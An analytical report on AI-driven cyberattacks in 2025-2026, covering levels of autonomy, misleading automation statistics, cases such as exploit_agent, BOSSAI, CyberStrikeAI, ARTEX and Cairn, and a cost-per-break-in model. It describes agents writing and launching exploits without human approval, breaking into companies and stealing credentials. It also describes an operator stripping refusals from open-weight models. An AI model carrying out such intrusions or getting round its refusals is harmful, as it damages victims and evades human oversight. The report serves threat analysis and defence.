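An analyst can be sure that a model wrote the malware on Tarn Valves' file server and still not know how much of the attack the model carried out. A person may have planned and directed all of it and used the model as a programmer, or may have typed one instruction and left the rest to the model. Reports describe such attacks as assisted, semi-autonomous or autonomous, often without defining these terms. Analysts can judge the model's role better by asking who chose the targets, who decided the next step and who could have stopped the attack.

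| Level | Who chose the targets | Who decided the next step | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted | A person | A person, with a model's advice or code | That person, at every step |
| Semi-autonomous | Usually a person | The agent for most steps, a person for the important ones | That person, whenever the agent waits for approval |
| Autonomous | A person beforehand, or the agent | The agent | Only someone who notices in time and cuts it off |

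An attack can run without supervision and still not be autonomous in this sense, because ordinary software can run unsupervised too. Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, followed fixed routines and spread unattended decades before language models existed. Bissa Scanner also followed a fixed routine, so AI only assisted that attack. By contrast, an agent inside Tarn's network decides the next step if it reads an error message and then chooses between trying another password and looking for another machine.

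How much the AI did on its own depends on whether the attack ever waited for a person, not on whether someone could have stopped it, since whoever controls the attacking server can always switch it off. If the agent asks before using an administrator's stolen password, for example, its operator can refuse. Otherwise, the operator has to be watching at the right moment to prevent that step. A provider can also stop an agent by closing its account, unless the model runs on the attacker's own machine.

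A person nearly always makes the first choice, even if it is only the decision to attack somebody. An attack on Tarn can therefore count as autonomous even if a person typed in Tarn's name, provided the agent needed no human decisions afterwards. Who picked Tarn still matters, because an agent that selects its own victims can reach companies its operator has never heard of.

The levels often fit one stage of an attack better than the whole. The thief who robbed online shops in September 2026 left most of the break-ins to agents, but gave instructions about hiding the card-stealing code. The Mexican government breach was semi-autonomous, because Claude usually ran several commands for each of the attacker's prompts.

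### What "90% automated" counts

Suppose an AI agent and one person attack Tarn together. The agent runs 980 commands and the person types 20. The agent works for nine hours, while the person spends one hour reading its reports and approving its plans. Ten decisions shape the outcome, such as which company to attack, which stolen account to use, what to copy and how much money to demand. The person makes six and the agent makes four. The agent accounts for 98% of the commands, 90% of the hours and 40% of the decisions, and a headline could give any of these numbers as the AI's share of the attack.

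The hours also depend on whether the count includes preparation. If the person spent 90 hours building the harness and used it only on Tarn, the agent did 9 of the 100 hours of work. If the person then attacked 99 more companies in the same way, the agent's total would be 900 hours and the person's 190, so the AI's share would be 83%.

None of these measures is very good. Counting commands overstates the role of an agent that fails a lot, like the one the Aurora ransomware gang used. If a quicker model did the same work on Tarn in four and a half hours, the AI's share of the hours (ignoring the harness) would drop from 90% to 82%, so counting hours understates the role of a fast agent. Counting decisions comes closest to measuring what most people mean by being in charge, but decisions are hard to count, because approving a list of fifty targets could be one decision or fifty.

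Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the GTG-1002 campaign but didn't say what it was counting, so the estimate shows little more than that the AI did a lot of the work.

### exploit_agent

On 16 November 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described a system that it called exploit_agent. "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived," Google announced (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). The evidence came from a server that an attacker had used to prepare attacks and left exposed.

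*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes a system that linked several AI agents to a mixture of leading models and models that ran locally. The system monitored popular web applications for updates. When an update appeared, it compared the old code with the new, worked out which flaw the update fixed, then wrote an exploit for that flaw and ran it in search of victims who had not yet installed the update.

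Attackers have long studied updates to find the flaws they fix, but the work took skill and time. Leaving an update uninstalled for three weeks, as Tarn did, is much riskier if an AI starts writing an exploit as soon as the update comes out.

The server held stolen data that appeared to come from French media, entertainment and education websites. It also held scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and installing webshells, which are hidden programs that let an intruder control a website. One script deleted rival attackers' webshells. Google attributed the system to a Russian speaker because of comments in Russian. This is modest evidence, since people reuse each other's code.

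People still set up the attack. They built the system, or at least installed it, chose its purpose, and supplied the API keys that gave it access to commercial models, which they had either paid for or stolen. The French victims suggest that a person chose the targets as well, although the pattern could also reflect which software those websites used. But between the arrival of an update and the launch of an exploit, the agents worked autonomously, deciding each step without waiting for approval.

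It is less clear how well the system worked. The stolen data shows that the operator got into real organisations, but a person could have used the other scripts on the server, so the data alone does not show that exploit_agent did so unattended each time. Matthews noted that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had breached. One comment called the operation a "pilot", which suggests that the operator was still trying it out.

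The attacks were also noisy. Google's analysts wrote that frameworks of this kind "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch. Broken exploits add to the noise. After the makers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reported that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. Criminals can tolerate the risk of detection better than spies can, so the first groups to give up human control are likely to be those with little to lose if they are discovered.

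### Two claims to be first

Otto wrote that Google's analysts believed this was the first cyberattack that AI had run from end to end, without a human "at any stage of the intrusion". Google's own statements are narrower. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at the company, calls it "the first example that we identified" of a threat actor using language models to find a flaw, write the exploit and use it to get into organisations. Her description stops there, leaving out lateral movement, data theft and any attempt to make money from the data. The words "we identified" also limit the claim to what Google has seen.

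Other remarks from Google fit this narrower reading. Mancini (2026), in *Google*, reported that the company's analysts put the threat at "Stage 5" of their scale, in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. InternetUA's *Google попередила про появу повністю автономних кібератак із використанням ШІ* (2026) reported that Google also forecast that simple attacks needing little or no human involvement could appear within three months and complex ones within six. Google would have had little reason to make the first forecast if it thought it had already seen a complete attack with no human involvement.

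A year earlier, Anthropic had called GTG-1002 the first reported spying campaign orchestrated by AI. It meant that AI had done most of the work across a whole campaign, with people still approving the important moves. Google's claim was that a shorter part of an attack had run with nobody directing it. Both claims can be true, and exploit_agent could be a first in Google's sense without being more capable than the GTG-1002 harness.

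Neither was the first break-in by an AI agent without human direction. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face that way in July 2026, though no threat actor was behind them. The September card thief's agents had also attacked shops with little supervision, though the thief directed the wider campaign. The distinctions between these cases are so fine that the label "first" is of little use. Readers will learn more by asking which stages ran without a person.

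### Thousands of credentials in six hours

In September 2026 Google reported that a criminal had used AI agents to collect thousands of other people's passwords and keys in under six hours. According to CyberInsider, the intrusion happened in the second quarter of that year, and Google based its findings on Mandiant's investigations and its own monitoring.

The criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then used them to run the agents. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* explains that the criminal gave an AI coding chatbot a simple prompt and a set of prepared instructions, and that the agents planned, built and ran the campaign. The six hours therefore include making the tools, which is fast, but they don't seem to include the original break-in or the time spent writing the instructions.

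The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) names only the agents in its headline and mentions the criminal in the text below. The theft itself does look autonomous. But the number of stolen credentials doesn't show how many victims there were, since a single server can hold hundreds. Most of the harm would come later, if the criminal used or sold the credentials.

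### BOSSAI

In November the security company Acronis described a lone operator in Taiwan who had connected 12 AI agents into a system called BOSSAI. Acronis based its report, *BOSSAI*, on an examination of the operator's infrastructure. Some of the agents built and maintained the system, while others looked for flaws and attacked. They targeted hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, including banks, universities, emergency services, online shops and gambling sites.

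The agents had instructions not to bother the operator, so they decided most steps themselves, with nobody on hand to stop them. They passed over some potentially lucrative targets, including a Honduran military base, because they judged those targets to be out of scope. The operator would probably have decided differently, which makes this unusually good evidence that the agents were making real decisions.

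The agents also made mistakes, invented findings and produced more material than one person could handle. Part of the problem was the quality of the models. Commercial models helped build the system but refused to attack anyone, so the operator used less effective open-weight models with their refusals removed. Acronis argues that agents' failures are badly underreported, which seems right, since attackers' servers are among the few places where anyone can see them.

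Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services providers, and the theft of medical and other personal data. The targets were in eleven countries, but the confirmed victims may be in far fewer. The motive is also uncertain. Acronis writes of "espionage campaigns" but also presumes the operator wanted to make money.

### Three attackers in Japan

TrendAI, Trend Micro's business security unit, examined three exposed servers that attackers had used against organisations in Japan. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) summarises the findings. Nothing so far suggests that the three cases share an operator, and they show how much the role of AI can vary among attackers with similar targets.

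- **Mostly automated.** In October 2026 an attacker used CyberStrikeAI, a publicly available harness, to divide the work among 44 agents. The harness could take an attack from reconnaissance to data theft and write the report. It tested at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan.
- **Led by a person.** Over 24 days in August and September, an attacker used a language model to speed up planning and the writing of tools. One victim had a mapping server that still used its default login details. The attacker took land and business records, Windows credentials and email data.
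- **Assisted.** An experienced attacker ran at least six campaigns between January and October, mainly against the devices that connect companies to the internet. AI only helped to develop the tools and scripts.

A person led the clearest theft in this account. TrendAI describes the activity against the 19 organisations as "validation activity", which means checking whether a suspected weakness is real. The system was productive, since each organisation had a report in the same format, but a report about a weakness does not prove that the system broke in.

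The number of agents is also a poor guide to danger, because it mainly reflects how the builders divided up the work. Having 44 agents doesn't necessarily make CyberStrikeAI more dangerous than BOSSAI, which has 12. A single model can play all 44 parts if the harness gives it different instructions for each. TrendAI's researchers concluded that AI had given attackers a bigger workforce, but "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors".

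### Agents launched, systems entered and harm done

Large numbers in reports about AI agents are often counts of attempts. In *Countering AI with AI* (2026), Joey Chen of Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, analysed 6,360 files from the exposed server of UAT-10147, a Chinese-speaking group that used AI to support its scanning and attempted intrusions. The files covered more than 650,000 systems that the group had scanned or listed as targets, but Chen found much more limited evidence of successful break-ins. His team separated confirmed events from unconfirmed successes reported by a scanning program.

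Chen's team also found strong signs of AI authorship in only 209 of the files, about 3%, and could not tell whether AI wrote the rest. It would be wrong to report that 650,000 systems were hacked, or that AI did the hacking.

Google's example of an August campaign against users of PaperCut, an Australian print management program, needs the same care. Models tested known flaws and compiled lists of targets, and attackers broke into some customers' systems. Information Age describes a campaign "against hundreds of organisations", which could mean hundreds of attempts or hundreds of break-ins.

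ARTEX, the penetration-testing agent, has the widest gap between launches and known harm. Its developer withdrew the code from the software-sharing site GitHub on 8 October 2026, after security companies had linked it to intrusions by state-aligned groups, but people had already copied it. According to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026), researchers at the security firm Intezer searched records of internet scans for ARTEX consoles, the web pages from which people control the agent. They found 8,427 exposed consoles between 1 June and 24 November, nine tenths of which first appeared after the withdrawal.

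These are installations, and many belong to researchers and authorised testers. The count is by internet address, so a console that moved to a new server counts twice. Half of the consoles were reachable for no more than about eight days, and about 4,200 were online in the final week. But the search could not find consoles that their owners had hidden from the internet, as a careful attacker would.

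Separate evidence indicates that attackers use ARTEX. According to Markovic, the FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes recent intrusions in which attackers used harnesses of this kind to automate much of the work. But nobody can work out the number of victims from the 8,427 consoles without knowing who ran them and against which targets.

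| Case | Who observed it, and how | Launched or attempted | Entered | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exploit_agent | Google, from an exposed server | Automatic exploits for newly fixed flaws | Number undisclosed | Stolen data on the server |
| Six-hour theft | Google, from investigations and its own monitoring | One campaign by several agents | One organisation's cloud systems, before the agents started | Thousands of stolen credentials |
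| BOSSAI | Acronis, from the operator's infrastructure | 12 agents against hundreds of organisations | Universities and emergency services providers | Stolen medical and personal data |
| CyberStrikeAI in Japan | TrendAI, from an exposed server | 44 agents against at least 19 organisations | Unclear from the tests alone | Unclear from the tests alone |
| ARTEX | Intezer, from internet scans | 8,427 exposed consoles, many of them legitimate | Unknown from this count | Unknown from this count |

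### Why public harnesses matter

ARTEX, Cairn and CyberStrikeAI are penetration-testing harnesses that anyone has been able to download. Companies have good reasons to want such tools. Tarn, for example, would want a tester to find its unpatched software before an attacker did. But building a good harness used to require somebody who understood both hacking and AI. The people behind GTG-1002 had to build their own, while a criminal in autumn 2026 could start with one that skilled programmers had already written and tested.

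A developer who regrets publishing a harness can't stop it from circulating. An English translation of ARTEX appeared on GitHub the day the original disappeared, and by 24 November people had copied the translation there more than 6,900 times.

Most of these tools have no known criminal use. *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) introduced an index of open-source harnesses for hacking with AI, which links each attack to a published report from a security firm, a government or a similar source. In November 2026 the index covered 154 harnesses. Fourteen had appeared in real attacks, by 26 groups, and seven were tied to confirmed breaches.

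So 9% of the harnesses have been used in real attacks and about 5% in confirmed breaches, but these percentages are a poor measure of the danger. Anyone can publish another harness that nobody uses, which would lower both figures without making any company safer. One popular harness can do more damage than a hundred obscure ones, and attackers have tended to share them, with almost twice as many groups as harnesses in the index. Seven is also a minimum, because a harness gets onto that list only if somebody detects the breach, identifies the tool and publishes the finding. The index also leaves out harnesses that attackers build for themselves and never publish.

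## Estimating how common AI-assisted hacking is

Calculating the share of break-ins that involve AI requires the number in which the attacker used AI and the total number of break-ins. Published reports give neither. They leave out every case in which nobody noticed the AI or wrote about it, and they have no total because many victims never discover a break-in or keep quiet about it.

The number of reports in a year is

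reports = N × d × p,

where N is the number of AI-assisted attacks, d is the share in which somebody detects the AI, and p is the share of detected cases that somebody publishes. Suppose attackers use AI in 10,000 attacks a year. If investigators detect the AI in 4% of them and publish a fifth of those cases, there will be 80 reports. If they detect it in 6% the next year and publish three tenths, there will be 180, although the number of attacks hasn't changed. Reports could also fall while attacks increase, if attackers got better at hiding.

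### The tracker's 289 reports

*AI Hacking Incidents*, the tracker that grades published cases by their evidence, listed 289 reports on 17 November 2026.

| Year | Reports | AI did attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

"Attack work" covers the 25 cases in which the AI reportedly ran on its own and the 67 in which it was semi-autonomous. In the other 197 cases, the AI assisted a person.

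Reports of AI assisting a person rose from 67 in 2025 to 98 in 2026, while reports of AI doing attack work rose sixfold, to about one every four days. Growing interest in AI would not by itself explain this difference, because it should have increased both kinds of report. Investigators may have become more eager to find and report attacks run by agents after Anthropic described GTG-1002 in November 2025. But Google, Gambit and Acronis all found such attacks in 2026 by examining attackers' servers, and by then attackers could download harnesses they once had to build. Much of the sixfold rise probably reflects a real increase in such attacks, though how much is unknown.

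The tracker grades 146 entries as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected. Of these, 57 have two or more independent publishers, 201 have one, and 31 are known only through an incident database. Keeping only the 57 would make the list better documented, but it would not improve the estimate, because large or strange cases are the most likely to attract a second publisher.

The entries also vary widely in scale. Each one represents an operation, so a campaign with 900 victims counts the same as a failed attempt in 2024 to fool LastPass, a password manager company, with the cloned voice of its chief executive. Publication dates affect the numbers too. Five of the 27 entries for 2024 are the state-linked groups that Microsoft and OpenAI named in a single announcement that February. The tracker dates all five to that month, although the hackers must have used ChatGPT earlier.

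Miessler built the site over a few weeks in autumn 2026, so he was searching for older cases long after they happened and may have missed more of them than of the recent ones. He warns that he has "definitely missed some and gotten some wrong". His launch announcement gives 286 incidents, including 174 in 2026, and both figures are three lower than those on the tracker's page.

### Leaving out deepfake fraud

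The list includes deepfakes, faked recordings or video of real people. Judging by the entries' names, all five cases in 2023 and ten of the 27 in 2024 involved deepfakes or cloned voices. Many of these were attempts to trick somebody into sending money and involved no break-in. Two more of the 2024 entries concern "LLMjacking", the theft of access to AI models, and the thieves may not have used AI to carry it out.

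A reader interested only in hacking might drop the deepfake fraud cases, which would leave no reports for 2023 and 17 for 2024. As an invented example, suppose these cases also make up a fifth of the reports for 2025 and a tenth of those for 2026, and that AI did no attack work in any of them. Dropping them would reduce the totals to 64 and 159, but the share of reports in which AI did attack work would rise from 16% to 20% for 2025 and from 45% to 50% for 2026. Growth would also look faster, with reports multiplying by 9.4 between 2024 and 2026 instead of 6.6.

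### What pushes the count up and down

Several pressures change the number of reports without changing the number of attacks.

| Pressure | Direction | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Up | Security firms and AI companies gain attention from AI cases, so they publish some that they would have ignored without the AI |
| Looser labels | Up | A fraud with a cloned voice or a scanner that AI helped to maintain becomes an "AI attack" |
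| More searching | Up | AI companies improve their detection, researchers look for exposed servers, and a tracker checks for new reports every day |
| Careful attackers | Down | They wipe their servers and leave no transcripts |
| Private models | Down | No AI company can see what an attacker does with an open-weight model on their own machine |
| Silent victims | Down | Some never notice the break-in, and others pay or recover without telling anyone |
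| Delay | Down, for recent months | Investigators often publish months after an attack |

These pressures don't necessarily cancel out. Publicity and searching have probably increased since 2024, which would exaggerate the trend. Cases go unreported every year because of the downward pressures, so the true number of AI-assisted attacks is almost certainly higher than the number of reports, even after removing the doubtful ones.

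Victims' own defences exposed none of the operations in Check Point Research's spring 2026 review. Check Point's explanation is that an agent's commands look enough like a skilled person's to get past the systems that watch for suspicious behaviour. Even a victim that notices the intruder may not notice the AI. Tarn's IT staff might find the break-in, trace it to a stolen password and correctly report that as the cause. The case would then be counted as ordinary hacking, so even a perfect count of break-ins would not give the share that involved AI.

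Researchers could estimate the number of AI-assisted attacks the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Biologists mark one catch, release it and see what share of the next catch is marked. Suppose an AI company finds 100 AI-assisted attacks in its logs, researchers find 40 on exposed servers, and four are on both lists. The company has then found a tenth of the researchers' cases. If it has also found a tenth of all attacks, there were about 1,000. But the method assumes that every attack could appear on either list. An attacker who runs a private model and wipes the server will be on neither, and a careless one is more likely to be on both, so the estimate would be too low. It would still be more informative than adding up press reports, if the companies were willing to compare their cases.

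### The claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, attributed 80.83% of the ransomware attacks it examined from 2023 and 2024 (2,272 of 2,811) to "AI-enabled" criminals. Two of its four authors worked at MIT and the other two at Safe Security, a company that sells security products.

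The paper lists the number of attacks by each of eight ransomware gangs, and these add up to exactly 2,272. The researchers labelled each gang as a user of AI and then counted all of its attacks. By that method, if one member of LockBit had once asked a chatbot to translate an email, all 815 of the gang's attacks would count as AI-driven. Removing LockBit from the list would cut the result from 81% to 52%.

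The evidence for the labels was poor as well. For four gangs, which together carried out three quarters of the supposed AI attacks, the paper cites advisories from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, pointed out that none of these advisories mentions AI. For a fifth gang, Akira, the paper cites an article about attacks it was "poised to unleash" in 2025, which can't show what it did in the two years before. FunkSec, which is also in the AI hacking tracker, has the best-supported label, but it accounted for only 74 attacks, less than 3% of the total. Siegel and colleagues also gave WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks. Both were worms that followed fixed routines and spread in 2017, five years before ChatGPT came out.

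The claim spread for months. In September, Sivesind (2025) told security professionals in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had "powered" the 2,272 attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". In late October the security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous", and MIT had taken it offline by 31 October. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, laughed at the paper, and laughed harder when he reached its methods. MIT also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

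Besides criticising the method, Beaumont argued that investigators still trace break-ins to stolen passwords and unpatched devices, and that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing" (quoted in *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*). He was right about the paper, but the way a gang gets in doesn't show whether it used AI afterwards. The Aurora gang, for example, usually brought in its AI agent after gaining access to a victim's network. The paper's withdrawal leaves the share of ransomware attacks that used AI unknown, and doesn't show that it was close to zero.

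### Verizon's 22,000 breaches

The American telecoms company Verizon publishes an annual study of security incidents that comes closer to providing a total. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (DBIR, 2026) covers more than 31,000 incidents in 145 countries between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025. More than 22,000 were confirmed breaches, meaning that data definitely reached somebody who should not have had it. Almost a hundred organisations contributed records, including forensic investigators, police forces and insurers. The sample is large but not random, because it includes only attacks that one of those organisations dealt with. Verizon acknowledges that it often lacks the details of a case.

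Attackers got in by exploiting a software vulnerability in 31% of the breaches, and with stolen login details in 13%. (These percentages leave out breaches that staff caused by mistake or by misusing their access.) In its press release, Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), the company wrote that 31% of breaches began this way "in an AI world". Those four words seem to have caused some confusion:

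- Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* had a headline saying that AI had helped hackers exploit vulnerabilities in 31% of breaches.
- Thailand's national cybersecurity agency repeated the error in ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026).
- The Chinese broadcaster CGTN went further, with CGTN's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, report says* (2026).

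The 31% figure covers every breach that began with a software flaw, whether or not the attacker used AI. AI might have helped with almost none of these breaches or with most of them. It might also have helped with breaches that began in other ways, such as phishing, so the figure is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share of breaches that involved AI.

The figure had been 20% a year earlier, according to *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Munera, 2026). AI may have contributed to the rise, but slower patching, which gives attackers more openings whether or not they use AI, could explain some of it. In 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38%. The median time to fix one rose from 32 days to 43, and the typical organisation had 50% more of them to fix.

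Verizon does report on how attackers use AI, but from different data. Munera explains that this part covers 793 threat actors whom Anthropic penalised for misusing Claude between March 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic confirms that it gave Verizon some results from its own study of banned accounts, so the two publications are not independent. Everyone in this group had used AI, so the data can't show what share of all attackers use it.

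The data is more useful for showing what help attackers wanted. The median threat actor sought help with 15 techniques, and some with 40 or 50. Most of the malware and tools they worked on used well-known methods, with a median of 55 existing examples. Less than 2.5% of the malware observations involved a technique with at most one known example. Verizon concluded that AI mainly helps attackers automate and scale up methods that defenders already know how to detect.

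Fewer than 1% of the 793 people or groups, so at most seven, were rated as high or critical risk. Their share of the harm could be larger than that, since GTG-1002 alone targeted roughly 30 organisations.

The two sources can't be combined into a useful estimate of the share of breaches that involve AI. Dividing the tracker's 80 reports for 2025 by Verizon's 22,000 breaches gives about 0.4%, but the tracker includes frauds and failed attempts that Verizon would not count as breaches, a single tracker entry can cover hundreds of victims, and most of the AI use in Verizon's breaches would have gone unnoticed. Verizon also notes that its data predates the latest models. The sample ends nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and a year before the attacks of autumn 2026.

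### What criminals discuss on forums

Researchers can also look for AI use in what criminals tell each other. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), Hughes, Collier and Thomas searched the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels for words related to AI. They kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and 10 December 2025, and used software to group them by topic. Two of the researchers analysed about 3,200 threads in detail, and one of them read more than 20,000 others.

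The number of threads is a poor measure of how many criminals use AI, because the search words included "model" and "prompt", which people also use in other discussions. The team also had a language model pick out threads about programming with AI, and it chose 2,603, or 2.7%. About a fifth of those were irrelevant. The rest were not typical of how forum members used AI, since random samples showed that other uses were far more common. A tracker of AI hacking has a similar weakness, because people who search for striking AI attacks will find them but learn little about everything else.

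Hughes and colleagues found plenty of interest in AI but little change in hacking. People used it most in businesses that were already heavily automated, such as filling websites with text to earn advertising money, running fake social media accounts and romance scams. Skilled programmers found it saved time on routine code. It helped beginners less, partly because they could not tell when the code was wrong, and ready-made hacking scripts were easier to use. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new vulnerability. They found hardly any discussion of agents for running criminal operations, and no serious malware for sale with a language model built in.

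Earlier studies were much smaller. Hughes and colleagues describe one that analysed 160 threads. It also found that criminals mostly tried to adapt mainstream AI products and had very little success with products made specially for crime. Another study examined 212 services that sold access to jailbroken models, but its data came from 2023, when models were far weaker.

The Cambridge team then extended its data to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads, and selected 575 for close reading. From January onwards, forum users adopted Claude for programming on a large scale, much as legitimate companies did. They mostly wanted ordinary software for illegal businesses. Some discussed agents, but largely for dull administrative work and running fake accounts. Many announced that they had finished a project with AI's help and then complained that they could not make money from it.

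These forums are open to anyone, so the study can't show what spies, closed groups or the most professional gangs do. Some of the trade may also have moved to services such as Telegram. The researchers recognise these limits but argue that an effective method would soon have produced sellers, guides and imitators on the forums. That argument is good for ordinary criminals but weaker for somebody with a profitable harness, who has a strong reason not to help competitors. There is also at least one counterexample from spring 2026. Check Point Research describes EvilTokens, a phishing service that its sellers advertised on forums. Its built-in AI reads a victim's stolen emails and drafts fraudulent ones in the same style, so buyers don't need to know anything about AI.

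The forum study can be right about most cybercriminals even if agents carry out a large share of attacks. Suppose 990 criminals each attack two companies a month by hand, and ten others each use an agent to attack 200. Only 1% of the criminals use agents, and a researcher reading their forums might never come across any of them. But agents carry out 2,000 of the 3,980 attacks, or just over half.

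## Calculating what an AI-run attack costs

A criminal whose agents attack 200 companies a month pays for tokens on all 200, so the price of one attempt means little by itself. The more useful figure is

cost per successful break-in = c/p + F/(Np),

where c is the model cost for each target tried, p is the share of targets that the attacker gets into, F is the campaign's fixed costs and N is the number of targets. Fixed costs, such as the time it takes to build a harness, stay the same whether the list has ten companies on it or ten thousand. The whole campaign costs cN + F and produces Np break-ins, and dividing the cost by the number of break-ins gives the formula.

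Irregular, the firm that built the exercises in which Claude broke into real companies, calls c/p the "cost per success". It proposed the measure as a way to judge whether a hacking task makes economic sense, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. (AISI is the AI Security Institute.)

### More than 100 companies for about $5,000

In October 2026 Snorre Fagerland, the NorForge researcher who had found exposed copies of the Cairn harness, gathered enough information to calculate figures for a real campaign. Cairn's agents record their discoveries on a shared board and use it to choose their next step. Fagerland could follow their attacks through the open control panels.

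Snorre Fagerland's *Inside Cairn* (2026) linked 14 of the panels, with more than 1,100 attack projects, to one Chinese-speaking operation. A Reuters story carried by Claims Journal attributed the operation to a single hacker, who started on 25 September. By mid-October the hacker's agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and had succeeded at more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. Fagerland estimated that the agents had used about $5,000 worth of tokens.

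In round numbers, c is $5,000 divided by 1,200 sites, or $4.17 per site. The success rate p is 100 out of 1,200, or 8.3%. Dividing $4.17 by 8.3% gives $50 per break-in. The result is the same whether the hacker tried 1,100 sites or 1,200, because the $5,000 paid for 100 break-ins either way. It is of the same order of magnitude as the $25 per company in the title of Sela's report on the September card thefts.

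The $5,000 is an estimate, and Fagerland presumably never saw a bill. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) gives a cost of around $5 per project, which would bring the total for 1,200 sites to $6,000 and the cost of each break-in to $60. The choice of model could affect the cost much more. The hacker seemed to be using a mixture of DeepSeek and Claude Code, and the prices of such models can differ widely. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a hacking test that used 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, $4.17 buys about 5 million tokens from Claude or 350 million from DeepSeek.

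It is also unclear what the hacker got for the money. Reuters could not establish how much data the agents had taken. Deere found no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information. The appliance company SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support information, and the engine maker Cummins was investigating a report about a site run by a supplier. Two smaller businesses acknowledged break-ins, but the other victims did not reply, so the evidence for most of the hundred successes comes from Cairn's own records. If only 25 of them gave the hacker anything worth selling, the tokens cost $200 per useful break-in.

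Successful break-ins typically took around 23 hours. A hundred of them add up to 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. The hacker finished in about three weeks because the agents could work on many sites at once. A typical victim would have most of a day to notice the probing.

Nobody has published the hacker's fixed costs. If they came to $10,000, they would add $100 to the cost of each of the 100 break-ins, bringing it to $150. The table shows how the cost per break-in would change with the length of the list if everything else stayed the same.

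| Sites tried | Break-ins | Tokens per break-in | Fixed costs per break-in | Total per break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 10 | $50 | $1,000 | $1,050 |
| 1,200 | 100 | $50 | $100 | $150 |
| 12,000 | 1,000 | $50 | $10 | $60 |

Almost all the cost of a small campaign is fixed. A free harness therefore helps beginners most, because they would otherwise have to spread the cost of building one over only a few victims. The last row is probably too optimistic, since a list ten times as long would include many less suitable sites.

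### What the token bill leaves out

The agents did almost none of the preparation. In a typical project, the instructions described the targets as real online shops in four countries. They also said that the shops had plenty of visitors and that a check had confirmed customers could place orders. Software seems to have done much of this sorting, but somebody had to set it up. The 8.3% success rate applies only to the sites on this prepared list, and the rate for random websites might have been very different.

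The hacker also needed servers for the 14 panels and probably others for stolen data. Servers are cheap to rent, but investigators sometimes take them down, as they did with the September card thief's.

Failed campaigns are easy to overlook because they leave fewer victims to write about. Another hacker whom Fagerland observed tried to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange, a much harder target than a shop's website. Suppose a criminal runs four campaigns at $15,000 each, and only one succeeds, producing 100 break-ins. Each break-in has cost $600, but a researcher who saw only the successful campaign would calculate $150.

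An attacker who gains access to a website still has to turn it into money. Fagerland thought the Chinese-speaking operation wanted lasting access to shops and payment systems "for later monetization". That could mean stealing card details and finding a buyer, or selling the access to another criminal for a fraction of what it might eventually earn. Either way, somebody has to launder the proceeds. Many forum users in the study by Hughes and colleagues got stuck at this point.

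The cost of an attack also includes the risk of arrest, even if the hacker is never caught. If a hacker would pay $1 million to avoid prison and has a 1% chance of going there, the risk is equivalent to a $10,000 expense, twice the token bill in the NorForge case. A hacker in a country that ignores attacks on foreigners may reasonably put the risk close to zero.

The token bill can also overstate what the attacker paid, because when hackers use stolen access to a model, the account's owner pays.

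### When an attack pays

Let V be the average income from a break-in after subtracting the cost of turning access into money, counting the many break-ins that earn nothing as zero. A campaign makes a profit if V is greater than c/p + F/(Np), which was $150 in the example with $10,000 of fixed costs.

If one in 20 of the hundred victims earns the hacker $5,000, the average is $250 per break-in and the campaign makes a profit of $10,000. If only one in 50 does, the average is $100 and the campaign loses $5,000. Even with free tokens, the second campaign would only break even, because too few of its victims earn the hacker anything.

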